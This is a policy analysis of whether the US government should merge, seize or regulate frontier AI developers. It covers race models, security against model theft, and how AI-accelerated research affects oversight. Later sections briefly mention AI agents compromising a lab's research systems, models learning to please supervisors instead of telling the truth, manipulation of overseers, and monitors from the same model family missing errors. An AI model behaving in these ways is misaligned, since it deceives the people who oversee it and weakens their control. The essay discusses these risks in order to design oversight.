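The safety case for a merger depends on the project using its lead to slow down when its models become dangerous. Slowing down would be easier than it is now in one way, because the government could stop a single project with one order, whereas each of four companies would want to know that the other three were stopping.

A pause might be harder politically. Forethought points out that if the government had justified the merger by the need to reach AGI before China, pausing would look like giving up, even with a longer lead. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States started it because it feared a German bomb, but the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its first weapon in July. This doesn't prove that such projects can't stop, because the war with Japan was still a reason to continue.

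Fear of falling behind could also make leaders accept far more danger than the Manhattan Project's leaders would have. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials determined not to fall behind might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI.

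Yet pausing can be in a country's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The paper gives a racing country a safety level of 0.85. If that means a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with 0, even a country certain to win the race can expect only 0.85 on average. It would then do better to let a careful rival win whenever *W* was less than 0.15. Leaders who believe that the loser will cease to be a great power put *W* close to 1, and by the same calculation they would do better to race.

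A pause therefore depends heavily on what leaders think will happen to whoever loses the race. An agreement with China could change those expectations, and Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI. A pause also depends on the project's design. Belfield's partnership would decide whether to continue before each new generation of chips, so its members could stop without cancelling a programme. A project with a ten-year budget and a deadline for beating China would lack these regular decision points.

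### One rule for every developer

A government could try to get the safety benefit of a merger by regulating all the companies instead. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a good reason to think this could work. In all three of its versions, the most capable team wins even when the race leads teams to cut safety, so a law that made every team choose full safety would make the outcome safe without changing the winner.

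Gan's model gives the same result as a formula. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning the prize, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. The hazard is the sum of the monthly risks, about 1.39 in total at full speed. With three labs, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, a month of delay must remove about 0.083 of it. Under a common rule that moves every lab together, the threshold is just *r*, or 0.0025, because no lab loses its place by waiting. A merger leads to the same threshold, since with one lab the formula also reduces to *r*.

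In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. If they all followed the shared rule that suits them best, this would take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. The gain would be much smaller if only one lab slowed down. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, would leave the risk at about 54 per cent, partly because labs would put more of their remaining compute into research. The White House Accord requires audits but doesn't limit speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.

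Some members of Congress want to go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the models | Limit on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | None reported |
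| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in what goes into training |

A licence to release a model, like the White House's present controls, does little about the race to develop it. The SAFE AI Act is the closest proposal to Gan's common rule. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the regulator could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. It is also the only proposal with a Republican sponsor. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the text is still a discussion draft.

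Regulation would leave all four companies in business, so they could keep checking each other, and no single body would control all frontier AI. Congress could also repeal a rule more easily than it could divide a merged project. But a merger would remove the companies' motive to race, whereas a rule would only forbid racing. Under a rule, each company would still gain by secretly going faster than the others, so the regulator would have to monitor the work inside each one. Better training methods are harder to measure than chips, which is a good reason to limit compute as well as capabilities.

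Neither approach binds China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that a state can sometimes control a race among its own companies, but that a race between states is hard to control. Gan's best common rule would add 51 months to American development, and China is on average seven months behind. Even a rule that delayed development by at most 12 months, which Gan estimates would reduce the risk to 47 per cent, would erase that lead. Without an agreement with China, the United States could therefore slow down only modestly under either system if it wanted to stay ahead. A merger would allow a longer slowdown only if pooling the chips lengthened the lead.

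### Hurrying to finish before a seizure

The prospect of a seizure could make the race worse before the government took anything. In Gan's formula, a constant chance of losing the company before it finishes works like a higher discount rate, because both make a later success worth less. If developers expect a 10 per cent chance each year of seizure without compensation, the monthly discount rate *r* rises by about 0.0088 and the threshold rises from 0.083 to about 0.109. Three labs would then put as much compute into research as the model allows, and the risk of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 81 per cent, the same increase as from adding a fourth lab.

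This holds only if finishing first makes the company safe from seizure, perhaps because it has become too powerful or has already paid out its profits. If the government were equally likely to seize every company after the race, finishing first would not protect any of them and the threshold would stay the same. If it took only the winner's prize, companies would have less to race for, and an expected loss of half the prize would lower the threshold to about 0.058.

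Owners who expect a fair price for a seized company have little reason to rush, so Ackerman's confiscation would be much more likely to speed up the race than a buyout at market value. Companies would also rush less if the government planned to seize them when their models reached a certain capability than if it might do so at any time, but they would then have a reason to hide how capable their models were.

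Regulation can also cause a rush, because a developer that expected limits on growth would want to train its largest models before they applied. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, and Gan's racing labs get through the whole period of greatest danger in the same time. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, but would have to find out about that work before evaluators were in place.

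## Theft and leakage of models

A lead over China gives the United States time to be cautious only as long as China can't steal the leading model. A government that takes over frontier AI can protect it with background checks, guards and counter-intelligence officers that companies lack. But some forms of seizure create extra copies of a model that could be stolen, and merging AI projects would put everything worth stealing in one place.

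### What a thief would take

Weights are the most convenient thing to steal, because a thief with enough chips can use them at once. But the file is very large, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the computers that store it. If the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is ten gigabytes a day, copying the whole file would take 100 days, which gives the company time to notice. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic already limits outgoing data, though in its network rather than in the hardware.

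Such limits hardly protect methods, which may be short enough to fit on a page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for methods to leak. The experts they consulted thought routes relying on people, such as conference talks, were highly feasible even for weak attackers. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know a whole method. Stealing the weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

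Code is nearly as easy to carry off as a written method, but a thief needs skilled engineers to make use of it.

Rivals can also get some of what they want without stealing model weights. In September 2026 three US security agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, points out that these companies avoid paying for safety work as well as for compute and engineering. American firms also sell training data to Chinese developers, according to Dagher (2026) in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*. A government that secured only the weights would stop neither practice.

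### How well the companies protect their models

The usual scale for AI security has five levels and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The table shows which attackers each level should stop, and what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer would have to do to protect its methods to the same standard.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures for protecting methods |
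|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic good practice |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good practice by industry standards |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Rules for classifying information, insider-threat programmes, separate networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in most of their standard operations | Isolated and shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
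| 5 | The best state agencies, in most of their top-priority operations | The same measures with stricter compartments |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3, which means they can probably stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. In *After Mythos*, published in May, the think tank IAPS also judged most frontier developers to be vulnerable.

Frontier AI companies had several security failures in 2026. In March Anthropic accidentally exposed information about its unreleased Mythos model, and then the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day its limited release began. In July the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts and got into the company's internal code. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand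 superintelligence to China* that the Hacktron incident proves a state could easily steal the companies' secrets.

Harjas's conclusion probably goes too far for weights. None of these incidents seems to have given outsiders a copy of a frontier model, and a company can guard one file more tightly than the code that hundreds of programmers use every day. The conclusion is more convincing for methods, because much of what a rival would want is in that code. A state that had succeeded would also be unlikely to announce it. Both companies now recruit from American intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

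### Four targets or one

Suppose that each of *n* independent developers has the same chance *q* of losing its weights to a thief over some period. The chance that all of them keep their weights is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one loses them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 10 per cent and there are four developers, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. A single project is safer only if its own chance of theft is below that. It could be three times as likely to be robbed as any one of the companies, at 30 per cent, and still be slightly safer than the four together.

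| Chance of theft at each developer | At least one of four | At least one of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 13% |
| 5% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 34% | 52% |
| 20% | 59% | 79% |

The last column shows what could happen if forced sharing of methods brought Meta, Amazon and Microsoft to the frontier.

Davidson and Hadshar are agnostic about security in their analysis of a single Western project. One reader replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Another supposed that attackers have a 50 per cent chance of success against a single project. If they had to divide their efforts among three projects, their chance might fall to 33 per cent at each, but their chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent.

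Unequal security does increase the risk of theft. If three developers each have a 5 per cent chance of theft and the fourth has a 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one theft is 40 per cent. Bringing the fourth up to the others' standard would reduce it to 19 per cent. So the objection supports a minimum standard for every developer at least as much as it supports a merger. The harm also depends on what the least secure developer has, since a thief who wants the best model gains little by stealing a weaker one.

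Davidson and Hadshar accept that one project would probably be more secure than several, but argue that several projects need only be secure enough. They expect that the US government could bring two to five projects up to level 4 and perhaps level 5, though they acknowledge that they are not security experts.

The formula also assumes that thefts at different developers are independent, which is unrealistic. Developers rent computers from the same few cloud companies, use much of the same software and hire each other's staff, so one flaw could expose several of them at once. For a given *q*, this makes a theft from at least one developer less likely, because thefts tend to happen together. Suppose that half of each developer's 10 per cent risk comes from flaws that all four share. The chance of at least one theft then falls from 34 to about 23 per cent, and a merged project would reduce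 it further only if its own risk were below 23 per cent. If all the risk came from shared flaws, the chance would be 10 per cent, but one successful thief would get all four models.

### A bigger prize

Davidson and Hadshar expect that merging AI projects would convince China that the United States considers AGI decisive and intends to dominate. China would then try harder to steal the model weights, and might start before the merged project had finished building its defences. One reader replied that a model of a given capability is worth the same to a thief whoever owns it. Another thought that early thefts would do less harm because early models are less dangerous.

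The two replies leave out the signal a merger would send to China, which could then value the model more highly. But China may do so without a merger. The Cairo Review argues that the more convincingly American developers describe their models as potential weapons, the more reason China has to see them as part of a national security project. The chief executive of Strider, which tracks state espionage, told reporters that spies already target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. A merger would therefore add less to China's efforts than it would have a few years ago.

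On a rough calculation, a merged project twice as well protected as four separate companies would be safer unless attackers more than doubled their total effort. Suppose attackers make one serious attempt on each company, with a 10 per cent chance of success each time. The chance of at least one theft is then about 34 per cent. If a merged project halved the chance of success to 5 per cent per attempt, its total risk would be 19 per cent from four attempts, 34 per cent from eight and 37 per cent from nine. China might well more than double its effort against a project that held the best American model.

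A successful theft would also do more damage. A thief who robs one of four companies gets that company's model and methods, while one who robs the merged project could get the knowledge of all four. The project could limit this damage by keeping its teams apart, but it would then lose some of the benefit of merging.

### The people inside

A merger would reduce the number of security systems that could fail, but might not reduce the number of people who could leak. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, a national project with 1,000 employees replaces three companies with 100 each because the government wants to beat China.

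The same formula applies to people. If each employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking an important method, the chance of at least one leak is 26 per cent with 300 employees and 63 per cent with 1,000. If the project let only 100 of its employees learn the method, the chance would be about 10 per cent. The risk therefore depends more on how many people know a secret than on how many work on the project. Private companies can compartmentalise too, but they have been reluctant to because researchers work faster when they can talk freely.

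Governments have a mixed record of protecting secrets. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project despite the project's guards and isolated sites. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how Chinese spies got into an important military aircraft programme through its less secure contractors and used that access to reach others. A national AI project would also need contractors, including chipmakers, builders and probably cloud companies.

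Vetting creates records that can themselves become a target for theft. In testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) mentions the theft of personnel records from the federal Office of Personnel Management. Those records included the forms on which applicants for security clearances disclose their debts, drug use and foreign relatives, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find people it can pressure. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

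The state still has much more experience of resisting foreign spies than any AI company. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) argues for military-grade protection of frontier AI, even though its writer has criticised excessive government secrecy. A merged project would probably keep out criminals and smaller states better than four companies do now. Davidson and Hadshar are less sure that it would do better against China, which has the greatest skill and the strongest motive.

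The other forms of taking change security less. A public shareholder gets no copy of the weights, so a public stake gives thieves no new target. If the state takes over one company and leaves the other three private, it can protect that company better, but thieves can turn to its rivals. If the state directs companies without owning them, any agency that gets its own copy of a model for testing or military use becomes another target.

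### Protecting companies without taking them

The government could offer much of the same protection to private companies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by Just Security on 30 November, argue that Washington must treat the companies' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. The eight measures they propose to the president would secure the companies while leaving them in private hands. Their view makes good economic sense because a company that loses its weights suffers only part of the harm, so it will spend less on security than is best for the country.

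President Trump has accepted some of this responsibility. In a June memo, he directed agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). IAPS proposes that the NSA help developers and data centres detect threats, through a voluntary partnership like those the NSA already has with other industries. It also wants more research on tamper-resistant hardware, and a small trial to find out what running models under advanced security would cost.

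Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, buildings and staff procedures for the highest level of security, so that it is available if the country needs it, without imposing it on every company now. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, recommend vetting staff according to the risk each person poses, so that American companies could keep hiring foreign researchers. A citizens-only rule would exclude many of the people who make the most valuable models, though it would be simpler.

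Voluntary help may not be enough. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, compare four approaches:

- **Mandatory standards.** A new regulator would inspect every high-risk developer, try to break into its systems, and suspend its operations if necessary. This gives the best protection against foreign states but costs the industry most, and it needs an act of Congress.
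- **Conditions on federal contracts.** The executive branch could impose these itself, but a developer could avoid them by not selling to the government.
- **Certification by the industry.** Companies would help write the rules, which might make them more willing to follow them, but the rules would probably be weaker.
- **Voluntary cooperation.** This burdens companies least and would leave security uneven.

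Only mandatory standards would reliably cover the developer with the weakest security. They would also stop researchers from escaping strict security by moving to a laxer American rival. If such standards reduced each company's chance of theft from 10 to 3 per cent, the chance of at least one theft across four companies would fall from 34 to 11 per cent. A merged project would then need much stronger protection to be justified on security grounds.

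*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests first protecting the models that developers use only internally. Some of these have no safeguards, and researchers have deliberately trained others to behave dangerously. Starting with these models would cost less than moving a whole company to level 4, and would let the company learn which rules its staff can work under.

### Sharing on purpose

Forced sharing deliberately hands over the model weights that all these measures are meant to protect. If a developer had to license its weights to ten companies, 11 organisations would hold them. With an independent 10 per cent chance of theft at each, the chance of at least one theft would be 69 per cent, and some licensees would probably be less careful than the developer. If the government ordered the developer to publish the weights, anyone could obtain them without stealing them.

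Davidson and Hadshar mention a more limited form of sharing, intended to stop one developer from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. Anyone who stole the weights from a buyer would get only the weaker model.

Sharing has one advantage over theft, because the government knows who has the model and can prepare, whereas it may not discover a theft for years. But a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it from everyone else, while published weights are also available to criminals and small states. Once weights are published, the remaining barriers to misuse are the skill and compute needed to use the model.

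The government can't fully undo either licensing or publication. This matters less for ordinary commercial models, because better ones soon replace them. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous long after it has stopped being worth selling.

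## AI that improves AI

A leaked or shared model does more harm if it can do AI research, because whoever holds it can use it to build a better one. That ability would also change what a government would gain by taking over a frontier developer, and how long officials would have to stop a dangerous project. Data from inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that came out in autumn 2026 conflict on how much AI already speeds up AI research.

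### What the companies' own data show

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal records. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and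 saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
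2. Researchers find better methods through experiments, which need compute too. If researchers and compute matter equally, the researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12, which is close. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give a speed-up of about three.

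OpenAI's figures show that AI agents are useful in research but still need human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counted 3.1 working days by AI agents for each working day by the company's research staff. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates varied widely around this average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75 per cent of the work on code that serves models to users.

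Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes a 29 November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The two statements are compatible if he meant only that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. A company may also have reasons to sound more cautious in a safety report than in an interview.

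*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provides the best evidence against imminent full automation. It compares forecasts with the OpenAI and Google data. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI's agents manage in practice, and 41 times those Google's manage. This makes a laboratory without human researchers seem further off. It weakens METR's finding less, because an agent that needs steering can still save a researcher a great deal of time. Better tests may not resolve the disagreement soon, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

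### When progress speeds itself up

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. Applied to AI software, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *E*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*)

The left side is the speed at which the software improves. The symbols on the right mean the following:

- *A* is the level of the software. If *A* doubles, a developer needs half as many chips for the same result.
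- *E* is research effort, by people or by AI.
- *λ* (lambda) determines how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If it is 0.6, doubling the effort makes research about 1.5 times as fast.
- *β* (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, then by the time the software is four times as good, the same effort produces only half the percentage growth.
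- *k* is a constant for everything else that makes research productive, such as good management.

While people do the research, effort grows only about as fast as a company can hire. Once AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). If *λ*/*β* exceeds 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is below 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

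Nobody knows whether the ratio for AI software is above or below 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated it for older kinds of software. Their estimate for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, was about 0.8. Estimates for other kinds, such as computer vision, were mostly higher but very uncertain. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with 1.2 in the middle. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten.

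Erdil has argued that a shortage of compute would hold the process back. Ideas need to be tested before they are of much use, and the tests need chips, which better software doesn't supply. If researchers and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, making the software twice as good on a fixed number of chips would double the number of AI researchers but raise total research effort by only about 41 per cent. Progress would then accelerate only if *λ*/*β* exceeded 2. A ratio of 1.2, which would produce an intelligence explosion if research needed only researchers, would instead lead to a gradual slowdown.

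One of the main disputes is therefore how far clever researchers can make up for scarce compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four developers. Researchers could easily replace compute in one version of their calculation, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

Anthropic's doubled pace doesn't establish whether the acceleration will compound. AI could raise research effort tenfold once, after which ideas would get harder to find and progress would slow again. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds instead, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though this extrapolates a long way from one uncertain year of data. But informed people have also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes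 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Pooling four companies

If the government merged four equal developers, the project would have four times the research effort of each one. With an illustrative *λ* of 0.6, it would do research 4^0.6, or about 2.3, times as fast as a single developer. It would be about 1.5 times as fast if *λ* were 0.3 and 3.5 times as fast if *λ* were 0.9.

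A merger would also partly relieve the compute bottleneck. AI researchers add only labour, but a merger combines the companies' chips as well as their staff, so the project could run more and larger experiments. The factor of 2.3 therefore holds whether or not compute is scarce.

While people did most of the research, the extra speed would gradually fade as the project used up the easier ideas, though it would keep the lead it had already gained. If AI did all the research, the project would stay 2.3 times as fast. The table shows how long the software would take to double in quality ten times, making it about 1,000 times as good. The times are based on a first doubling that takes a single company four months, a fixed number of chips, and research effort that rises in proportion to *A*.

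| *λ*/*β* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | One company | Four companies merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% longer | 67 months | 29 months |
| 1 | The same | 40 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 30 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 19% shorter | 19 months | 8 months |

A merged project with a ratio of 0.8 would finish slightly ahead of a single company with a ratio of 1.2. So a government's decision to merge the developers could affect the speed of self-improvement as much as the answer to the question Davidson and Erdil disagree about.

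The calculation probably overstates the gain, because the four companies already learn from each other. They hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and guess at each other's methods. If half of every company's research soon benefited the other three, each would already have the equivalent of 2.5 companies' effort, and a merger would make research only about 1.3 times as fast.

Bureaucracy could also reduce *k*. With the full factor of 2.3, a merged project would have to lose more than 56 per cent of its productivity to be slower than a single company is now. If companies already share half their results, a 25 per cent loss would be enough. Security rules and government procurement could plausibly reduce productivity by that much.

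The loss of varied approaches is harder to include in the equation. Four companies can try four different ideas, and when one works the others copy it. A single director might devote most of the chips to a favourite idea. That would do little harm while everyone agreed on what to try next, but it could waste years if the idea failed. Hastings-Woodhouse's paper on a centralised project suggests a separate team for each approach to safety research, and the project could organise its other research the same way.

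The merged project could devote three quarters of its combined resources to safety and still improve its software as fast as one company does now. Any of today's companies would fall behind its rivals if it did the same, and this is probably the best argument for a merger once AI does the research. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, so the project could use the extra resources without waiting for thousands of new human specialists.

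But progress on safety might still lag, because AI learns most easily from tasks with clear scores. A researcher can tell within hours whether a new method makes training cheaper, but may not find out whether it makes a model more trustworthy until much later, in a situation that nobody tested. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, and much safety work is not well specified. The project would need people to judge the results, and adding chips would not increase the number of people who could do so.

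### More organisations that can start

If a government forced developers to share their models, more organisations could start using AI to improve AI. Weights alone have not enabled recipients to train the next model, but a model that can do AI research supplies much of the expertise they would otherwise have to hire.

The recipients would still need compute. With the same software as the leader and *λ* at 0.6, a company with half the leader's resources would do research about two thirds as fast, and one with a tenth would do it about a quarter as fast. If *λ*/*β* were 1.2, the leader would complete ten doublings in 30 months, while the company with a tenth of the resources would complete fewer than two.

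A single transfer would therefore not keep the recipients level with the leader, even though everyone began with the same model. To stay level, they would need the leader to hand over each new generation. A follower that received every new model could build on it without developing the generations in between, so developers have a strong reason to keep their best research models to themselves.

Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would be a greater danger than the smallest recipients because they have much more compute. Forced sharing could let all three run a fast version of the self-improvement process within months of each other. A small company working alone at a quarter of the leader's speed would take almost six years to complete the first five doublings, which would give inspectors time to notice.

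Other forms of seizure do less to determine who can start automated AI research. A state that owned half of every company might vote against such research, but owning shares would not in itself stop any company from going ahead. If the government took over one company, it could decide how to use AI there, but three private rivals would continue. Controls on release barely affect automated research because it happens inside the companies. Mowshowitz observes that public models alone show little sign of faster progress since the launch of Mythos, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

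### One large failure or several chances of failure

Each project that automates its research could lose control of the AI it builds. If four independent projects each have a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous failure, the chance that at least one fails is 18.5 per cent, by the same formula as for thefts. A merged project could therefore be more than three times as likely to fail as any one of the four and still leave a lower chance of any dangerous failure.

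If the four companies' projects shared all their flaws, they would fail together or not at all, and the chance of at least one failure would be only 5 per cent. A merger would then reduce the risk only if the merged project were more careful than the companies. If half of each company's risk came from shared flaws, the chance would be about 12 per cent.

The developers probably share many flaws, because they use similar designs, train on similar data and reward their models in similar ways. If one of these methods teaches a model to please its supervisors instead of telling them the truth, it may well do so at every developer. A badly configured server or a reckless manager is more likely to affect only one company. The case for fewer projects is therefore stronger for accidents caused by careless work than for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

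The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. If one of four similar companies lost control of a model, the other three would have comparable models and chips to respond with. If a project that held nearly all the compute lost control, few others would be able to help. But an intelligence explosion could put one company so far ahead that its rivals would be unable to help either.

Rivals can also catch mistakes before they become disasters. Suppose four organisations each have a 50 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 94 per cent. A single project has only a 50 per cent chance unless it sets up independent checks. In practice rivals do worse, because they can test a released model but not one that a competitor uses only internally.

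This loss is more serious when AI does the research. Each generation of models helps train and test the next, so an unnoticed flaw in one could pass to all its successors. If the project used the same family of models to monitor the work, the monitors might miss the same errors as the models they check. Companies with separately trained models can at least use one family to check another.

A merged project could keep two separate families of models, each with half the resources. Each half would do research about 1.5 times as fast as one company does now, compared with 2.3 times for a fully merged project. Giving up a third of the speed might be worthwhile if it gave each team's work an independent check. The teams would have to be free to report each other's errors, and their director would have to avoid moving everyone to whichever model was ahead.

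Outside reviewers can replace some of the checks that rivals provide. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. A government project could also let METR review its models, but military secrecy would make it harder for METR to publish such a disagreement.

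### Running a single project safely

Hastings-Woodhouse's paper describes how to run a centralised US project that could slow down or stop if its models became too dangerous. She takes no position on whether the United States should create one. She thinks central control would help because the project could apply a single set of limits without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. Separate companies have trouble committing to such limits. She points out that Anthropic's policy, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

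Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power over the project. Before the project trained a model with a new level of compute, or used one for a new kind of research, its staff would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the risk was acceptably low. They would do so at four points:

1. before the main training run begins;
2. after it ends, and before the further training that shapes the model's behaviour;
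3. before anyone uses the model inside the project, including for AI research;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or compute.

The board would have to approve each step by more than a simple majority. It would judge only technical safety, and other officials would decide what to do with the models and how to deal with a rival country.

The paper recommends a separate research plan for AI that improves AI. The board would set firm limits on how much authority an AI system could have, and human oversight would have to increase as AI sped up the work. The project would also plan how to use automated researchers on safety as well as capabilities.

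Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The project would appoint one person to carry out these requests and keep that person away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee who requested the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the staff's right to halt training, but thinks limiting an unapproved halt to about an hour would reduce the damage.

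She also expects the project to need long pauses. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a board that followed its own rules would sometimes have to refuse permission. She borrows the idea of a safety case from nuclear power, where a reactor's designers have to show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate such a number.

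The plan's timetable for reports needs strengthening if research speeds up sharply. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests regular reports, such as every quarter, with extra ones whenever effective compute grows by a set amount or a model shows a dangerous ability. If a company's software becomes twice as good every four months, the software of a project moving 2.3 times as fast would do so in less than two, and would be more than three times as good by the next quarterly report. Oversight would then depend mostly on the extra reports. OpenAI's policy required tests at each doubling of effective compute, which the project would reach every few weeks.

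The second is the board's focus on the project's largest model. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that limits on one model may do little to slow research overall. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down a service it used for training and paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions on its Astra model because of signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

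OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute freed by new controls. A board that wanted to stop self-improvement, and not just make one model safer, would therefore need authority over the chips. It could then move them to safety research, use them to serve customers or switch them off. Central control has its clearest advantage here, because one order could reassign all the compute.

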